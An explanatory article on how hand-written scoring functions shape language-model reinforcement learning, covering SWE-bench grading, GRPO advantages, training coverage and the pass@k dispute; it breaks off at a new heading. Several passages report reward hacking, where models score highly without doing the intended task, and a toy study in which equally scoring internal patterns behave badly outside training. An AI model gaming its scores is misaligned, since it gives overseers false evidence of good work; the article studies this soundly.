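# Hand-written reward functions in language model reinforcement learning, and what they leave out of training

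## Training a language model on scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use it as a late stage of training. The rule or program that turns an attempt into a score is called a *scoring function* (the technical literature mostly says "reward function"). Somebody has to supply this function, so the model practises only what somebody has found a way to score.

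### The training loop

Training begins with *pretraining*, which uses no scores. Developers run a neural network over enormous quantities of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that this gives a model broad knowledge of the world but does not make it follow instructions, so developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample responses. The *starting model* is the model as it stands when reinforcement learning begins.

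Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe what happens next. The developer gives the model a task and a set of actions it may take, and the model makes an attempt, usually several. A *grader* then applies the scoring function to each attempt; the grader can be a program, another model or a person. Finally the training algorithm shifts the weights so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those made in low-scoring attempts less so. The altered model goes on to the next batch of tasks. Nobody has to show it a correct solution at any point in this loop, because its own better attempts take the place of examples. (If every attempt at a task gets the same score, there is nothing to prefer and the model learns nothing from it.)

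A *trajectory* is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions, the results its tools return and its final answer. For a mathematics problem it may be a single long text, while for a programming job it can run to dozens of steps, each depending on the result of the one before. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the main formal difference between older training, in which the episode ends after one response, and newer training, in which the model's actions change an environment it only partly observes.

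### One coding task from start to finish

A small bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library, illustrates all the parts of this process. Fixing it is one of 2,294 programming problems that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for *SWE-bench* (2023). They built the collection to test models, but training sets are now made in much the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints the SymPy problem as an example of a good one.

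A user filed an issue (a public bug report) because the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error message about a variable used before it had a value. A contributor later repaired the function and added a test for it in the same change. To make this a task, the benchmark's software resets the repository (all the project's files) to the commit, or saved version, just before the repair. The model receives the text of the issue and the code at that commit, but not the contributor's repair or the tests.

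The model's tools determine what it can do next. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on thousands of tasks of this type. They gave it ordinary shell commands for listing, reading and running files, an edit command that replaces a range of lines, search utilities, and a submit command that ends the attempt. In one possible trajectory on the SymPy task, the model searches for the definition of `kernS`, runs the failing expression to reproduce the crash, finds the path through the code on which the variable never gets a value, edits the function, runs the expression again and submits.

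Now the grader takes over. It restores the repository to the starting commit, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's edit and runs the tests, which fall into two groups. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass on repaired code; here there is a single assertion, that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests succeeded before the repair and must still succeed, to catch an edit that fixes one thing and breaks another. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Writing τ for the trajectory, the score is

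$$R(\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every test in both groups passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The grader gives no partial credit. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains, a half-finished repair, a repair that breaks something else and a failure to produce any valid edit all count the same. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. Golubev and colleagues sampled ten trajectories for each problem. If three of the ten passed, the pass rate would be 30%, and the update would make those three more likely. A related measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

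People chose nearly all of this arrangement. A SymPy contributor wrote the decisive test. Jimenez and colleagues picked the 12 projects and narrowed about 90,000 candidate changes to 2,294, keeping only accepted changes that resolved an issue, touched the test files, and made at least one failing test pass. For training, Golubev and colleagues kept 7,249 of the 21,336 tasks in a similar collection. They dropped tasks whose solution touched more than seven files or ran to 500 lines or more, tasks that a language model had rated as unclear or flawed, and tasks whose tests gave different results across 50 runs. They also lowered the scores of attempts that took too many steps.

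A *hand-written scoring function*, such as a set of unit tests or an answer key, uses criteria that people set for a particular task. The SymPy test is one, even though its author wrote it only to keep a bug from coming back. The test also produces a *verifiable reward*, a score that an automatic check computes against a definite standard.

A definite standard can still be the wrong one. In another SWE-bench task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the repaired code to raise a warning with exact wording, which the contributors had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer flagged tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI concedes that this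 procedure was probably too strict. The 500 tasks it kept make up SWE-bench Verified. Tests can also leave out qualities that matter. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), another survey, lists efficiency, security and readability beside correctness among the goals that a reward function must combine into one number. The SymPy score covers only correctness, and only on the inputs that were tested.

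Even a signal this crude teaches a model a good deal. Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. Fine-tuning it on its own successful trajectories raised that to about 20%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39%. Given ten attempts, the final model solved 58.4%. These are 2025 figures for a mid-sized model. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper on faulty tests, cites a February 2026 post in which OpenAI explained why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability.

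### Offline environments and training coverage

The *environment* is the setting in which a model acts, including its files, tools and simulated applications. For the SymPy task, it is a copy of the project with the right version of Python installed. Barber and Denain give other examples, including an imitation of the Airbnb website, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and an imitation of Excel, where it must build a pivot table. A single simulated spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks.

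All of these are *offline environments*, which developers prepare in advance, can reset at will, and run apart from live use. Resetting matters because the attempts being compared must start from the same place. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) credits executable environments like these with making test-scored reinforcement learning practical for software. Separation from live use matters because a model in training fails constantly, and its failures in a copy of a repository harm nobody.

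Training in an offline environment is different from *offline reinforcement learning*, an established term that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) defines as learning from a fixed, pre-collected dataset of interactions without actively exploring the environment. A model in an offline environment does explore, because it produces new trajectories with its current weights in every round and the environment responds to whatever it tries. "Offline" here means that the model has no contact with real users and their work.

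*Training coverage* is the range of tasks, situations and solution strategies in the scored trajectories a model learns from. Developers limit it when they choose the tasks, and the model limits it further because strategies it never tries are never scored. Lee's *The Training Grounds* (2026), a practitioner's guide to building environments, calls the choice of tasks "a design decision with direct consequences" and warns that an agent trained only on tasks with known answers never learns to reason under ambiguity. Lee offers this as experience and reports no experiment to support it, but the filters that Golubev and colleagues used show how such a gap can arise. They had good reason to remove tasks with unclear issue descriptions, which produce noisy scores, but removing them also gave the model less practice at interpreting vague bug reports, which programmers do all the time.

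### From game scores to learned rewards and back

Reinforcement learning with deep neural networks had its first great successes in games, where the score comes with the rules or a programmer can write it down in a few lines. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this situation is unusual. The reward for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores highly without doing what the task's author intended. This is usually called *reward hacking*.

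Their way round the problem was to learn the reward. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which was better. A second neural network, the *reward model*, was fitted to these choices on the assumption that the chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the total reward r̂ that the network assigns to each:

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{e^{\hat r_1}+e^{\hat r_2}}$$

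Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The agent then trained on the predicted reward instead of a hand-written one. With about an hour of human feedback, it learned to do a backflip in simulation. The researchers had seen no clear way to write a reward for backflips by hand.

The same difficulty was worse for language models, because nobody could write a formula for a good answer to an open request. Yang and colleagues date the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Annotators compared responses, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences, then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became the standard way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

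Rule-based scores then came back, in a wave that Barber and Denain trace to OpenAI's o1 (2024), which trained on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with two rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward checked whether the response was correct. On mathematics problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a rule could verify it. On competition programming problems, DeepSeek used a compiler to run the code against predefined test cases. The format reward checked that the model had enclosed its reasoning in designated tags. The two rewards counted equally, and neither measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek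 sampled 16 answers to each question. During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues say they did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power and complicated the whole process.

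For general requests, the finished R1 still relied on learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from an earlier DeepSeek model's preferences on 66,000 pairs of responses. Guo and colleagues used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. They also added a rule that rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language. The rule slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people found the result easier to read.

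When no rule can score the work, developers can also skip the separate reward model and ask a language model to grade the work directly. A language model used this way is called a *judge model*, and it often follows a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria.

### Abilities that nobody has scored

R1 tended to be weak where its training tasks were hard to score. Guo and colleagues report no great improvement over the company's previous model on software-engineering benchmarks, and they attribute this to slow evaluations, which kept them from using large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks. They could not build a dependable reward for writing, so for such tasks they used human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Faster machinery can solve the problem of slow tests, but it is much less clear what would count as a reliable test of an essay, or of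 advice whose value shows only months later.

There are four views on what to do about abilities that nobody has scored. One is that developers should keep writing scoring functions and building environments until they cover the important kinds of work. Another is that judge models should grade the work, since they can assess work that no fixed test captures. A third is that models should learn from real use, where the consequences of their actions provide the signal that prepared environments lack. The fourth is that training on some tasks will improve performance on others outside the training set, an effect called *carry-over* (or transfer), and that this will happen enough that most abilities will never need a score of their own.

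## How a scoring function decides what the model practises

The four views differ on how far scored training reaches, and the answer depends on how scores change a model. Four filters stand between the work people want done and the behaviour a model learns. First, much of that work cannot be turned into a training task. Second, of the tasks that remain, only those the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails change its weights. Third, training does not directly encourage qualities that the grader does not check. Fourth, because the model generates its own training data, strategies that score well early tend to crowd out others that would have scored just as well.

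### Which tasks can enter training

*Verifiability* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lists three conditions a task must meet for a model to practise it in this kind of training. The task must be *resettable*, so that each attempt can start afresh, *efficient*, so that the model can make many attempts, and *rewardable*, so that an automatic process can score each one. The SymPy repair meets all three. A negotiation with a real supplier fails the first, because the supplier remembers the last offer. A field trial of a new crop fails the second, because each attempt takes a season. A model can write a thousand essays in an hour, but essay writing fails the third condition because no simple program can score whether an essay is worth reading.

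Karpathy argues that models trained on scores automate work that somebody can verify, much as earlier software automated work that programmers could specify step by step. Models can improve at other tasks only by generalising from training on something else, or through "weaker means like imitation". He therefore expects them to improve much faster at mathematics and code than at creative and strategic work or tasks that need context and common sense.

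The conditions are matters of degree, and developers can spend money to meet them more fully. Slack, the workplace messaging program, can't be reset while real colleagues are using it, but a developer can pay for a copy that can be. One person whom Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a high-quality copy at around $300,000, while simpler website replicas cost about $20,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Training costs more, at about $2,400 in computing power per task, according to an estimate Barber and Denain cite. At these prices, developers build environments for work they expect to pay off.

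Karpathy made this second influence explicit a few months later. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a write-up of a talk, he attributes the pattern of strengths to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His example is chess, at which OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes the improvement to a large amount of chess data that somebody at OpenAI had decided to add to the pretraining text, though some people took it for general progress. The example shows that a developer's choice can produce a spike in ability, but it isn't evidence about scored attempts, because that choice worked through pretraining. He also gives a rough formula that multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value, but no measurements to support it.

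Barber and Denain's interviews with people in the industry give this idea some support. The founder of one environment company told them that the labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", so he or she expected training on office work, such as expense reports and customer records, to grow quickly. A model may therefore be poor at something because nobody could score it, or only because nobody thought scoring it was worth the cost. Karpathy himself thinks that people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of judge models to score writing.

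### Why only mixed results teach

Once a task is in the training set, its scores have to change the weights. Write π_θ(τ|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ produces the trajectory τ when given the task x. Training tries to raise the expected score,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\,R(\tau).$$

To raise it, the algorithm needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases J fastest. It cannot get one from the grader, since a compiler or a test suite returns a number and gives no hint of how to improve it. But only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives the *policy gradient*:

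$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big].$$

The expectation is an average over the model's own attempts, so the algorithm can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled trajectory, it moves the weights in the direction that makes that trajectory more probable, in proportion to the score. The logarithm of the trajectory's probability is a sum over the tokens the model wrote, and the same score multiplies every term, so a useful step and a pointless one in the same successful attempt get equal credit.

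With scores of 0 and 1, this version learns only from successes. Algorithms improve on it by subtracting an average score, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes below-average attempts less likely. The common method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the average over a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt i gets an *advantage*,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

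which takes the place of R in the gradient.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the SymPy task and two pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. These advantages sum to zero, so the total upward push from the two successes equals the total downward push from the six failures. Rarer successes get more weight, so a single pass in 64 attempts has an advantage of +7.9. If all the attempts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

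The model's pass rate p and the group size n determine how often that happens. Since (1−p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail and pⁿ the chance that all succeed,

$$P(\text{mixed group})=1-(1-p)^n-p^n.$$

With a pass rate of 1% and groups of eight, only about 8% of groups contain both passes and failures, so the developer generates roughly twelve groups that provide no training signal for each one that does. With a pass rate of 2% and groups of 64, about 73% of groups are mixed. If the model always or never passes a task, none are mixed, however large the groups.

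Developers therefore choose tasks by pass rate. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested also including some tasks at 0%, because they can become learnable once the model has improved on easier ones. The same interviewee suggested dropping tasks when the pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, about 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both successes and failures, so the reason for dropping the tasks is presumably that the model can learn more from harder ones. Because the training set follows the model's current ability, work far beyond that ability stays out even when a perfect test exists.

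*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with a deliberately trivial task. The researchers rewarded models only for producing one exact line of film dialogue. Qwen2-7B, which initially had about a 3.5% probability of producing the line, showed no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Reinforcement learning succeeded quickly when the researchers first trained models to produce the line more often, but failed when they first trained models to avoid it.

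Clay and colleagues also tried partial credit. For the film line, the score measured how many single-character changes would turn the model's output into the target. For a competition mathematics problem, a judge model gave credit for any of five intermediate results. Failed attempts can still differ in score under such schemes, so the model has something to learn from. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit applies only to all-or-nothing rewards, and that a sufficiently detailed and correct score can teach behaviour with a negligible starting probability. This exception is important, but someone who already knew the solution had to write the partial credit. The researchers could do this accurately for the mathematics problem because they studied only one.

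### What the grader does not check

The score is the only property of an attempt that affects its advantage. If two repairs pass the same tests, they get the same advantage, even if one is clear and the other is hard for the next programmer to understand. Clarity can still change during training because it can be correlated with something the tests measure.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, worked out when this happens. Take any feature that an attempt either has or lacks, such as descriptive variable names. In a group of G attempts, let n be the number of successes, of which k⁺ have the feature, and let k⁻ be the number of failures that have it. Up to a positive factor, the pressure on the feature is

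$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n},$$

the share of successes with the feature minus the share of failures with it. In the group of eight with two successes, suppose that one success and three failures have descriptive names. Both shares are one half and there is no pressure. If both successes happen to have them, the difference is +0.5, and descriptive names become more common although no test looked at them. Such coincidences tend to cancel out over many groups, and what remains is any real connection with passing. A feature that helps attempts pass will spread whether or not anyone wants it, and one that makes no difference to passing will drift.

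Their main experiment shows the indirect pressure. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters under a fixed set of rules, then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to teach it to reduce a long string to a single target letter. The score covered only the format and the final letter, so a step that broke the rules was not penalised directly. GRPO still kept illegal steps rare, because they were more common in failed attempts. They compared this with *rejection fine-tuning*, which discards the failures and trains the model to imitate its successes in full. That model kept making many illegal steps, because it imitated any that appeared in successful attempts. A model can therefore learn from its failures about qualities that nobody scored, provided those qualities affect whether the attempt succeeds.

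Many qualities do not affect success in that way. Karpathy complains that coding agents write code that works but is bloated, brittle and full of copied passages. He suspects that training includes no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. He infers this from what the models produce, but we would expect it from the formula too, because duplicated code passes a test as easily as tidy code, and the inconvenience comes months later, after the environment has been reset.

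The scoring function also doesn't measure what goes on inside the model. The research group Geodesic simulated a model with three internal patterns. One usually failed the training task. The other two did equally well on it, but one of them behaved badly in situations outside training. Behaviour outside training depended heavily on which of these two was more common at the start, but the training results looked identical either way, so a training curve alone could not reveal the difference. Geodesic stresses that these are toy models and do not prove that language models learn this way.

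### How rewarded strategies crowd out others

In reinforcement learning, each update changes the attempts the model will make next, whereas the examples in ordinary supervised training stay the same. If a strategy succeeds a few times early on, the model uses it more, which gives the strategy more chances to succeed.

A second simulation from Geodesic reduces this to a few lines. A model chooses between strategies, where strategy k has probability π_k and score r_k, and the average score is r̄. The update to the model's preference for strategy k is proportional to

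$$\pi_k\,(r_k-\bar r).$$

Suppose two strategies both score 1 and have starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and everything else scores 0. The average score is 0.3, so both have the same advantage, 0.7. But the updates are 0.14 and 0.07, because the model tries the first strategy twice as often. The gap between them grows, and the more common strategy keeps getting larger updates. Geodesic proves that, with smooth updates, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good strategies keeps growing as long as some worse strategy remains. When the algorithm learns from small random samples, as it does in practice, even two strategies that start with equal probabilities can diverge by chance.

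In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026) describe the same effect in diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model can reach the same answer by filling in the text in many different orders. These orders all earn the same reward, because the reward depends only on the answer, but training reinforces only the ones the model happens to sample. They call this "trajectory locking" and prove that a model cannot produce more kinds of solution than it has paths to reach them.

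Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model π₀. Write y for a complete response. The training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

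$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, let Z be the constant that makes the right-hand side add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z − β D_KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π equals π*. Training to the optimum therefore means multiplying each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score, then rescaling.

With β = 0.1, the factor for a response that scores 1 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the factor for one that scores 0. Suppose only one solution to a problem scores 1, everything else scores 0, and the starting model produces that solution with probability 0.001. Its weight rises to about 22, against 0.999 for everything else, so its probability becomes about 96%. If it started at one in a million, it would reach only about 2%. If it started at exactly zero, the product would be zero and the solution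 would never appear, however high its score.

Unlimited training would end up there, but a real run may never do so. A group of 64 samples contains the one-in-a-thousand solution only about 6% of the time (1 − 0.999⁶⁴), and in the other groups the model has no success to learn from. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) builds a theory on this dependence on the starting model. One of its results is that sampling many answers and keeping the best, which is the simplest way to exploit a score, works only if pretraining has put enough probability on good answers.

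In the formula, two solutions that both score 1 have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the starting model. Concentration on one of them therefore comes from learning from samples with a weak penalty or none, and a different algorithm might avoid it. Ahmadi and colleagues tried this by training a diffusion model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, to match a distribution of the same form as π*. The trained model outperformed the starting model on all four of their main mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the gains persisted with more samples per problem, up to 16.

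### Few bits, well aimed

Reinforcement learning often brings large improvements within a few hundred steps, which pretraining could not do, even though a pass-or-fail score carries far less information than pretraining feedback. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 17 bits of information, so a text of 10,000 tokens could carry up to 166,000 bits. A pass-or-fail score on an attempt of the same length carries at most one bit, when passing and failing are equally likely. At a pass rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits on average.

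A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning supplies far fewer bits than pretraining, but nearly all of them bear on what the developer wants. Most of what pretraining teaches has little to do with any particular task. Predicting the next word of a bug report, for example, helps a model repair software only incidentally, whereas the single bit at the end of a repair attempt records whether the repair worked. The results of Golubev and colleagues fit this explanation. Their model gained more from reinforcement learning than from imitating its own successful trajectories token by token, although the comparison is not clean because one stage followed the other.

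Reinforcement learning improves abilities unevenly because its whole signal comes from the scored tasks. Pretraining improves a huge range of abilities a little, because the text contains traces of nearly every human activity. Reinforcement learning also needs a capable starting model, because the few bits of information it provides about the scored tasks can adjust skills that are nearly in place but could not teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add *mid-training*, further next-token training on material that resembles the tasks to come, to raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning begins.

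This argument is informal and is not backed by measurements of signal and noise. It also overstates the quality of the score in two ways. First, even a correct score on a long attempt gives equal credit to thousands of tokens, most of which did not matter, so the signal is noisier than "one bit about success" suggests. Second, the score rewards the right behaviour only if passing the check means doing the task. Experiments on carry-over from scored tasks can separately test the prediction that unscored tasks gain little.

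### The dispute over new solutions

If training can only multiply existing probabilities, it may never give a model a solution that the starting model lacked. Researchers have mostly tested this with pass@k. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model succeeds in one attempt, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems it can solve at least once in many attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that solves each problem in a set with probability 1% has a pass@1 of 1%, but with 256 attempts per problem it solves about 92% of them. If training turns it into a model that solves 70% of the problems with probability 90% each and never solves the rest, pass@1 rises to 63% while pass@256 falls to 70%.

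*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing starting models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B, and other models were added for programming and for problems with diagrams. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models solved more problems. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version did.

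During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six different algorithms gave similar results. Raising the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the starting model still solved more problems when both models were given enough attempts. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.001, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Making the trained model's sampling more random, to match the variety of the starting model's output, closed only part of the gap between the two models.

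Luck probably doesn't explain most of the correct answers a model finds in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the starting model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is a poor explanation for the programming results too, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

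They then tested whether the trained model's solutions were already probable under the starting model. For two competition problems, they computed the probability that the starting model assigned to 16 of the trained model's responses. These seemed to be the responses the starting model was already most likely to write. Two problems are weak evidence that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the starting model. Stronger evidence is that the starting model could also solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model solved.

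Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above its starting model at every k. A network can therefore learn to solve problems outside the starting model's range, but practising alone does not get it there, at least in the kind of training runs that Yue and colleagues examined. They left open whether much more training would change this.

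Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied to that point a month later, in May 2025, in a paper called *ProRL*. As Abdulsalam and colleagues summarise it, *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. This is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining text contained, and the starting model may already have been able to produce an apparently new solution with low probability. Several groups have since built small artificial worlds in which they control everything the model has seen.

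Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on generated arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then applied reinforcement learning at several levels of difficulty, counting an answer as correct only if every step was also correct. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce such gains.

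The same study varied how much the model had seen of a setting before reinforcement learning began. During pretraining, the model learned to solve long problems in one setting but saw only the simplest problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model failed to transfer its skills to the second setting when that setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining material. At 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems.

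Abdulsalam and colleagues examined the solutions a model found in their letter-rewriting world. They limited each attempt to 256 tokens and set problems whose step-by-step solutions would not fit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts that combined several steps into one. The pretraining data contained only single steps. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model learned to solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because the rules were known, the researchers could confirm that the model's shortcuts were valid. These shortcuts became more common than single steps after about 12,500 training iterations.

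A repeat of the test used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. All these successes used at least one valid shortcut.

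The starting model practically never produced these solutions, but the problems were hard because of the token limit. The model already knew the individual steps, and with more room it might have solved some of the problems the long way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can assemble known steps into new procedures, and weaker evidence that it can enable a model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve under any conditions. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. They emerged reliably only when pretraining had included reductions in sustained sequences, and not when it had included about as many in isolation.

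Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether knowing two operations separately is enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Both operations act on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Qu taught three small models each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, and gave some versions 100 or 300 worked examples of the operations in combination. All versions then received the same reinforcement learning on problems that combined two to four operations. The results for two of the models on 150 new problems were as follows.

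| Model and worked combinations seen | pass@1 before → after | pass@64 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, none | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B, 300 | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

Qwen3-1.7B could do both operations but learned nothing from practising them together, because it never got a combination right. With a hundred examples it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made those successes more frequent. Gemma-3-1B was only an apparent exception. Its success rate rose from zero to nearly half, but Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training began, which was enough for learning to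 start.

Gemma's result also shows a limit of pass@k. A model may still be able to solve a problem that it has failed 64 or even 1,024 times. After 1,024 failures, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and a training run samples far more attempts than that across its tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a fixed number of attempts. By this standard, the model's range has grown if it can solve previously unsolved problems within the same large number of attempts, even if it had a tiny chance of solving them before training.

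On that reading, the two sides are much closer than they first appeared. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which pretraining text covers heavily and where pass@k has little room to rise. The controlled studies found that pass@k did rise on problems just beyond what the model had seen. But those studies used tiny, artificial worlds, and Yue and colleagues tested modest models from early 2025, so neither set of results establishes a limit for the largest training runs. All of these studies found or assumed that, with all-or-nothing scores, a model that never succeeds at a task learns nothing from attempting it.

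Developers therefore have to keep choosing tasks throughout training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue advise them to pick problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but sometimes solves when given many, and to repeat the selection as the model improves. If the model never solves a problem, people who understand the work must first provide examples, easier versions or partial credit.

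## Gaps between passing the check and doing the work

Researchers can measure what a check leaves out by having the people who would use the work review examples that passed. They have done this most carefully for software, where tests already exist and open-source maintainers, who decide which changes go in, can say whether they would accept a given fix.

### Code that passes its tests

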